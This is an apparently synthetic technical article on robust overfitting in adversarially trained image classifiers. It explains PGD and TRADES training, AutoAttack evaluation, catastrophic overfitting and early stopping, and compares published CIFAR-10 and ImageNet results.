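# Robust overfitting in adversarially trained networks

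## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

A small, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training, the standard defense, makes such changes to the training images and trains the network to classify them correctly. If training runs long enough, accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then falls, even though it keeps rising on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this failure robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

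### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had correctly labeled "panda". They moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labeled the altered photograph "gibbon", though a person sees no difference between the two pictures (reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

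Changes this small work because their effects add up across inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Each input moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, and even a 32-by-32 color thumbnail has 3,072 inputs.

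Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one, so every robustness figure comes with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An image file stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every number in the image up or down by as many as 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

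The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the values share one budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, which Rice and colleagues also tested, the attacker could change one value by 128 levels and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them within the budget.

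### The training objective and the attack inside it

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. It is usually trained on one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. With these labels, cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

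Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make this loss small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and a network f, it reads:

minimize over θ:  Σᵢ max { L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the permitted change δᵢ that raises the loss L most. The outer minimization is the training. If the loss were small for every permitted change, no permitted attack could succeed. A low value would therefore guarantee robustness, but only on the training images, because the sum includes no others.

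Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size. Goodfellow and colleagues had a cheap approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the full ε at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an ℓ∞ budget one step is:

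δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ; θ), y)), −ε, ε)

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image and moves each pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. If the resulting change from the original image exceeds the budget, projection brings it back to the edge. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. For ℓ2, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε. The altered values must also remain valid pixel values.

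If α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a random starting change has moved a value from 120 to 125, and the gradient there stays positive, the first step takes the value to 127. The second would take it to 129, but projection brings it back to 128. Ten steps can move a value by 20 levels, and the permitted range spans only 16, so a value that starts at the wrong end can still reach the other. Researchers write the number of steps after the name, as in PGD-10.

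### One batch through a training update

Training goes through the images in batches, typically of 128. For each image in the batch the program draws a random starting change within the budget and runs ten PGD steps, each of which costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The weights stay fixed all this while. The program then passes the altered images through the network once more, pairs them with the labels of the originals, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The update, in the notation of *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), is:

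θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σᵢ ∇θ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of images in the batch and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The program discards the altered images afterwards. By the next epoch, or pass through the training set, the weights have changed, and the attack on each photograph starts from a new random point. Training therefore hardly ever uses the same altered image twice, so it is a little surprising that the network can overfit to these images at all.

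Each update takes eleven forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore say that adversarial training is usually more than ten times slower.

This procedure does not obviously lower the min-max objective, because changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a downhill direction for the objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because common network components have kinks where no gradient exists and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

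### TRADES

PGD adversarial training uses only altered images. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps a separate term for the clean ones. In the form now common, the loss for one image is:

L(f(x), y) + β · max { KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term does not use the label, so it penalizes predictions that change under attack whether or not they were originally correct. PGD approximates the maximum here too, but it starts from slight random noise because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

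Raising the weight β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of a small network on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.031 (just under 8/255), β = 1 gave 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% robust accuracy under PGD-20. With β = 5, the figures were 81.72% and 50.64%. The usual choice is β = 6.

### The usual experiment

Much of the evidence on robust overfitting comes from one experimental setup and its close variants. The dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32-by-32 color images in ten classes. The network is either ResNet-18, an 18-layer design in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, or a Wide ResNet, which has the same kind of blocks with many more channels in each layer. WRN-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and is ten times the standard width. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs in batches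 of 128, which is about 78,000 updates at 391 per epoch. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Their training attack was PGD-10 with α = 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

A learning-rate drop is a sudden cut in the size of the weight updates, which lets the weights settle after a period of large, noisy moves. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. A validation set is a group of labeled images kept out of training and used to choose between checkpoints or settings, so that the test images can be saved for the end. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. Studies of robust overfitting usually compare the best checkpoint, the one with the highest robust test accuracy, with the final one.

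Researchers repeat the experiment on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is often 4/255.

The setup has changed little since then, except that training runs are shorter. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, but trains for 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps the same ten-step attack and also trains for 100 epochs, with cuts at 80 and 90. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) trains for 110 epochs, with cuts at 100 and 105. These differences matter when comparing figures across papers, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to start falling after the first cut. Rice and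 colleagues train for 100 epochs beyond that point, while the newer papers train for only 10 to 25.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack give different numbers

An image counts toward robust accuracy when the attack fails on it, but an attack may fail only because it is weak. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that the network would classify correctly under every permitted change. For example, Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

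Mądry and colleagues had evidence that more PGD search would not find much higher losses. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports figures that only partly support this. The best checkpoint of its PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 52.64% accuracy under PGD-10 and 51.22% under PGD-1000, so 990 extra steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The C&W attack, which was introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and uses a different loss, lowered it to 50.11%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 47.74%. In these tests, the loss an attack maximized and the way it updated the input mattered more than the number of steps.

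Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, where they traced PGD's failures to several causes. PGD's fixed step size lets the loss level off too early. The cross-entropy loss is also a problem because when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient direction to follow. Multiplying the network's raw output scores by a large constant can cause this without making the network any more robust. Croce and Hein also criticized evaluations that rely on PGD, or on weaker related attacks such as FGSM, without a different type of attack to catch what they miss.

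Their remedy combines four attacks whose settings never change:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD with a ratio loss replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between raw scores, which rescaling cannot affect, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
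- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and observes the scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The combined figure can therefore never exceed the lowest of the four, and it is often slightly below it, because different attacks succeed on different images. Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, show both effects (all figures are accuracies in percent):

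| Training method | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| A 2019 defense by Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |

The third network's gradients vanish, which makes it look almost invulnerable to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss. When Croce and Hein divided its raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, ordinary PGD began to work. Across 49 networks from published defenses, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13. The difference was only about three points for PGD adversarial training, which fell from 47.04% under PGD-20 to 44.04%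 under AutoAttack, and for TRADES, which fell from 56.43% under PGD-1000 to 53.08%.

PGD usually overestimates the robustness of adversarially trained networks only somewhat, but the error can be large. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in random seed. One scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, which is an ordinary gap. The other scored 28.72% and 10.42%, so PGD ranked the two networks in the wrong order. The cause was gradient masking, in which the loss surface around each image becomes so jagged that gradients point the attack in the wrong direction, even though successful attacks still exist. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, cut the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. This happened in seven out of ten runs with β = 3 and batches of 256, and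 in none with β = 6.

Masking can also distort how robustness appears to change during training. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), networks appeared to gain robustness to PGD late in training, some suddenly and by a large amount. Under stronger attacks, including a PGD variant that rescales the scores, they had almost no robustness.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But its two APGD attacks alone can take a thousand gradient steps per image, too many to repeat after every epoch. Researchers therefore tend to run PGD on a validation set each epoch to select a checkpoint, and AutoAttack at the end to test the network, as in *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026).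 As a result, most published curves of robust accuracy over training are measured with PGD. These curves are reasonable evidence that robustness rose or fell if accuracy under AutoAttack changes in the same direction between at least the best and final checkpoints.

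## What robust overfitting is and what it is confused with

Robust overfitting occurs when a network's robust accuracy on the test set, measured under the attack used in training, falls while its robust accuracy on the training set is still rising. The fall is relative to the network's own earlier checkpoints, so low robust accuracy alone does not count, and neither does robust accuracy that levels off. Researchers usually measure the effect by the best-to-final drop, which is robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust test accuracy at the final one.

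Rice and colleagues first described the effect as robust loss that keeps falling on the training set but rises on the test set. But loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives the correct class of an attacked test image a probability of 10% at one checkpoint and 1% at a later one. The cross-entropy loss on that image doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, but the network gets the image wrong both times, so robust accuracy stays the same. A rising test loss may therefore only mean that the network has become more confident in predictions that were already wrong.

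### The CIFAR-10 curve

The best-known example comes from a Wide ResNet of ten times the standard width, which Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 to replicate Mądry and colleagues' experiment. They tested the network with the same PGD-10 attack they used in training. The first 100 epochs look normal. Shortly after the learning rate drops at epoch 100, robust test accuracy jumps to its peak of 56.8%. It then declines, averaging 48.6% over the last five of the 200 epochs. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, and clean test accuracy rises slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

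A test image counts against robust accuracy if the network misclassifies it without an attack, or if the network classifies the original correctly but the attack succeeds. At the best checkpoint, the first group made up 13.9% of the test set and the second 29.3%. At the end of training, they made up 13.4% and 38.0%. (This assumes that any image classified correctly under attack is also classified correctly without one, which should nearly always be true.) The whole decline in robust accuracy therefore comes from attacks succeeding on more of the images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. Someone who watched only clean accuracy and the training curves would have thought the network was slowly improving.

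The curve has been easy to reproduce. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a variant of ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used the same learning-rate schedule as Rice and colleagues and reported that a ResNet-18 typically peaks between epochs 100 and 120.

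### Other datasets, and what happens to clean accuracy

With PGD adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found a drop in robust test accuracy on all four datasets they tried, under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The table gives the accuracies in percent. They tested with PGD-10, except on ImageNet, where they used five PGD steps under ℓ∞ and seven under ℓ2.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Drop | Clean, best | Clean, final |
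|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
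| ImageNet | ℓ2, unclear | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

The last budget is unclear because the paper gives it as 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in its main text and 3 in its description of the experiment. The attack took steps of length 0.5, which suits a radius of 3 best because a single step would overshoot 76/255 (about 0.3).

"Best" in this table is the highest reading of the run, whereas "final" is an average over five epochs. The highest of many noisy readings will exceed the average even if nothing is declining, so the comparison overstates the drop a little. The overstatement hardly matters for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The 1.2-point drop on SVHN is small enough that noise could explain it, but the learning curve shows robust accuracy declining after the ninth epoch. On ImageNet, the final robust accuracy under ℓ∞ had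 a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so 22.8 is a rough figure.

Noise can produce a drop from the best to the final robust accuracy even where there is little or no robust overfitting, so the drop is best read alongside the accuracy curve. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 extra images, with labels assigned by another network, robust accuracy under PGD was 59.8% at the best checkpoint and averaged 52.9% over the final epochs, a drop of 6.9 points. They attributed most of this difference to variance between epochs. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs, and the curve showed no severe decline.

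The ImageNet runs also differ from the others in that Rice and colleagues did not train the networks from scratch. They continued training two robust ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had released, using a low learning rate. The ℓ∞ network started at 33.6% robust accuracy and briefly improved to 37.3% before it deteriorated.

Clean accuracy rose slightly in five of the eight runs. It fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, by 13.5 points on ImageNet under ℓ∞ and by 23.1 points on ImageNet under ℓ2. Rice and colleagues write that clean accuracy degraded on CIFAR-100 generally, but in their figures it fell between the best and final checkpoints only under ℓ2. Clean accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 66.1% in a TRADES run on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, although they found no published settings for that case and used the attack settings from their PGD experiments. Clean accuracy therefore only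 tends to hold up, and the definition should not depend on it.

The same split shows that most of the robust accuracy lost in the two ImageNet runs came from a general loss of accuracy on new images, whereas none of the CIFAR-10 loss did. Under ℓ2, the share of test images that the network misclassified without any attack grew from 40.1% to 63.2%, which accounts for 23.1 of the 31.8 points of lost robust accuracy. Under ℓ∞, the growth in these errors accounts for 13.5 of the 22.8 points lost.

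### The robust generalization gap

The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set at one point in training. Researchers knew about it before anyone had named the decline. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fit the training set almost perfectly under PGD. Its test accuracy was about 87% on clean images but only 47% under attack, leaving a robust generalization gap of about 50 points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% robust test accuracy and a small gap.

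Schmidt and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result overfitting, which it is in the ordinary sense, because the network did much better on the images it had trained on. But a gap between training and test accuracy doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. If robust accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the training set and from 50% to 52% on the test set, the gap grows from 10 points to 28, but the last checkpoint is still the best one.

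Robust overfitting always widens the gap between training and test accuracy, because training accuracy rises while test accuracy falls. Going back to the best checkpoint recovers the lost test accuracy but leaves whatever gap existed at that point. *Does Order Matter* (2026) likewise treats poor robust generalization as the broader problem and robust overfitting as a closely related phenomenon in which continued training makes test performance worse.

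Schmidt and colleagues may well have trained their network past its peak robust accuracy. Its 47% robust test accuracy is close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of their CIFAR-10 run, which was eight points below that run's best checkpoint. We can't tell from one pair of training and test accuracies, because robust overfitting is only visible across a series of checkpoints.

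### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting has a similar name but is a different failure. It mostly affects one-step adversarial training, which replaces PGD with FGSM, usually from a random starting point. This reduces the forward-backward passes per update from eleven to two. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even improves.

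*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case of catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At its best checkpoint, the network had 54.69% clean accuracy, 34.31% accuracy under FGSM and 26.01% under PGD-10. By the end of training, clean accuracy had risen to 80.80% and accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, had risen to 76.62%. FGSM had become nearly harmless, but accuracy under PGD-10 had fallen to 0.00%.

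Rice and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how to detect them. In catastrophic overfitting, the network has adapted to a weak attack, and running PGD on a batch of training images is enough to reveal this. Robust overfitting can't be detected this way, because the network withstands PGD on the images it trained on and the problem appears only on new images.

Robust overfitting is also slower than catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, by Chao Pan, counts an event as catastrophic overfitting only if PGD-10 accuracy on validation images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The decline in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run was far more gradual, at 8.2 points over about 100 epochs.

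Pan explains the collapse in terms of the path the weights take. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%. During that fall, between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The one-step attack no longer found harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

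Pan also kept a running average of the weights, w̄, which changes more slowly than the weights w themselves. Throughout the collapse, this average retained 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan could then examine the networks that lie on a straight line between the two:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α going from 0 to 1

Along this line, with the training attack recomputed at every point, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69% to 77% of its value, falling steeply from an α of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Gradient descent corrects the weights only in directions where the loss changes. If the robust and collapsed networks have almost the same training loss, nothing pushes the weights back once they have drifted.

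This explains well why the network fails to recover, but it seems to me to explain less completely why the network leaves the robust region.

Pan attributes the drift mainly to noise in the gradients. But under plain FGSM training, Pan also finds that the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average with it, which noise alone would not do.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the altered images. FGSM uses the label to compute its changes, so the changes can contain information about the label. They argue that the network learns to detect this information, much as a backdoored network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. To test this, they added a loss term that pushes the direction of each image's change away from the average for its class. With this term, the same training method did not collapse and finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10. The result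 supports their explanation, though the extra term may also have stabilized training in some other way. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the weights and the other concerns what the network has learned to detect.

Methods designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting do not always succeed. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty fast adversarial training methods, three times each, under identical conditions. ELLE, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 percentage points between runs. Pan and Yao take this as a sign that catastrophic overfitting occurred.

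The number of attack steps does not reliably distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes catastrophic overfitting as more prevalent in one-step training, which does not rule it out in multi-step training. The two failures may also share part of their cause. Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that the onset of either failure coincides with a sudden increase in the number of training images that the network classifies with high confidence. Removing those images from training reduced both failures.

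### Borderline cases

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting as robust test accuracy peaking immediately after the first learning-rate drop, then falling significantly. This fits CIFAR-10 but not SVHN, where robust test accuracy began to fall before that drop. Rice and colleagues started their SVHN runs at a learning rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reaches only after its first drop. They suggest that the SVHN runs were already past the threshold at which robust overfitting begins. A definition that requires a learning-rate drop would wrongly exclude these runs.

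Rice and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, a one-step attack. With the recommended step size of 10/255, a long run ended in catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided this, but accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% at the best checkpoint to 40.2% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.6%. They count this drop as robust overfitting and conclude that the effect is related to how robustness generalizes, not to the strength of the training attack.

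This case does not strictly meet the definition, because the network was trained against FGSM and tested against PGD. The definition requires the two attacks to match in order to exclude networks that were only ever robust to a weak attack. A stronger test attack is acceptable as long as the network also withstands it on the training images.

*Seen and unseen classes.* Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, use the term "robust generalization overfitting" for something other than robust overfitting. They work with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Adversarial prompt tuning keeps the image and text encoders fixed and trains on attacked images, adjusting only a few vectors that replace the words around the class name. Because the class name remains separate, the tuned prompt can also be used for classes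 absent from training.

Chen and colleagues tuned such a prompt on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, and attacked it using PGD with perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm. During training, the loss under attack remained stable on test images from the classes used in training but rose on images from new classes. The difference between this loss and the clean loss also stayed nearly constant for the seen classes and grew for the unseen ones.

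Chen and colleagues illustrate the cause with a two-dimensional toy problem. One feature identifies the class everywhere. The other separates the training classes by twice the distance, but its relation to the label reverses for the new classes. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relies mostly on the second feature, so it is highly robust on the seen classes but has 0% robust accuracy on the new ones. They distinguish this from robust overfitting, in which performance declines on new images of the same classes. Their experiment showed no decline on those images.

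## Early stopping and the defense gains it erased

When robust accuracy peaks partway through training, the simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the peak. Rice and colleagues found that it raised plain PGD adversarial training to the level of TRADES, which suggested that TRADES and other newer methods had improved little on it. In later tests with more equal settings, TRADES led by one or two points under strong attacks, whereas its lead had first appeared to be almost ten points under PGD-20.

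### The procedure

Early stopping needs a validation set. After each epoch, the program attacks the validation images with PGD, measures robust accuracy, and saves the weights if that accuracy is the highest so far. The last weights saved are the final model. Despite the name, researchers often run the whole training schedule, because robust accuracy might reach a higher peak later.

The attack is essential because clean accuracy alone would usually not reveal the decline. It also adds little time to training. In one ResNet-18 run logged in Rice, Wong and Kolter's code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020), a training epoch took about 277 seconds, and testing on all 10,000 test images with PGD-10 took about 52. At that rate, 1,000 validation images would take about five seconds.

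To test the procedure, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint with the best result on the held-out images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-10. The best checkpoint of the run, which they could identify only by looking at the test set, had 53.3%.

A sample of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint, even though a robust accuracy near 53% measured on it has a standard error of about 1.6 points. We test every checkpoint on the same images, so much of this error cancels when we compare checkpoints. Missing the best checkpoint by a few epochs also makes little difference to robust accuracy. In the logged run, which cut the learning rate after 60 epochs, robust test accuracy stayed between 51.6% and 52.6% for the next nine epochs.

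A fixed stopping point is less reliable. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, one epoch after the learning-rate drop is often best, but in the logged run that epoch was about a point below the peak, which came four epochs later. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used the same 200-epoch schedule on a Wide ResNet and found the most robust checkpoint shortly after the second drop, not the first.

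Some papers use "early stopping" for a different technique, which ends the attack on each training image early without changing the number of epochs. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tried three versions of it on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 86% and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than a percentage point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to about 46%.

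### PGD training against TRADES

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.031. Mądry and colleagues' network, the standard example of PGD adversarial training, reached 47.0% under the same attack. The difference looked like a large improvement in the training method.

But the two networks came from different stages of training. The TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops training at epoch 76, as Pang and colleagues point out, while Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. The TRADES network was therefore probably near its peak robustness, and the Mądry network well past it.

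Rice and colleagues removed this difference in two ways. They first attacked the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained Wide ResNet with Zhang and colleagues' attack. The checkpoint had 57.7% robust accuracy, against the published 56.6% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 attack was slightly stronger, despite having half as many steps, and gave 56.8% for PGD training and 55.0% for TRADES. They then ran TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, where its robust accuracy was only 49.4%.

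In the introduction to their paper, the figures of 56.8% for PGD training and 56.6% for TRADES come from different attacks, although they describe the attack as the same. When both networks were tested with the same attack, PGD training led by 1.1 or 1.8 points.

How far does this support their conclusion that early stopping can match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training? It depends on several premises:

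- *The networks were the same.* Rice and colleagues say so, but they give the depth as 28 layers, and Zhang and colleagues give it as 34. If the difference is real, it probably worked against PGD training, because Gowal and colleagues found that deeper networks were more robust.
- *Neither method gained from the choice of checkpoint.* The PGD figure is the highest of 200 readings on the test set, whereas the published TRADES network came from a fixed epoch. This favors PGD training. The test with 1,000 held-out images suggests that the advantage is only a few tenths of a point, although that was a single run.
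- *TRADES stands for the other methods.* Rice and colleagues also name logit pairing, feature denoising and matrix estimation, but TRADES is the only one of the four that they reran.

Croce and Hein provided better evidence on the other methods by running AutoAttack on 25 published CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network had 53.4% robust accuracy, and the only three networks that did better had all used additional data. But the early-stopped network was twice as wide as the usual one, which helped both its ranking and its narrow lead over the original TRADES network, which had 53.1% at ε = 0.031.

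### The comparison with equal settings

Rice and colleagues' comparison also had a flaw that they did not discuss. They set weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, to 0.0005 for PGD training, while the TRADES code used 0.0002.

Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with both methods at both settings and reported results from the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

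| Training method | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50 | 54.60 | 50.94 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04 | 57.41 | 53.83 |

PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by 2.0 points under PGD-10. Rice and colleagues in effect made this comparison and found a similar gap of 1.8 points. When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES beats PGD training at either value, by 2.2 and 1.6 points under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

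Weight decay matters here partly because networks with less of it start to overfit sooner. That can't be the whole reason, because Pang and colleagues also cut the learning rate much earlier for the two smaller weight decay values they tested, just before those networks began to overfit, and the networks were still less robust than the one trained with 0.0005.

Gowal and colleagues reached a similar result with a stricter procedure. They chose every checkpoint by attacking 1,024 validation images with PGD-40, then tested on the full test set with a mixture of AutoAttack's two gradient attacks and the MultiTargeted attack. With a WRN-28-10, PGD training had 50.8% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over ten runs. TRADES and MART both had 51.9%. MART is a related method whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

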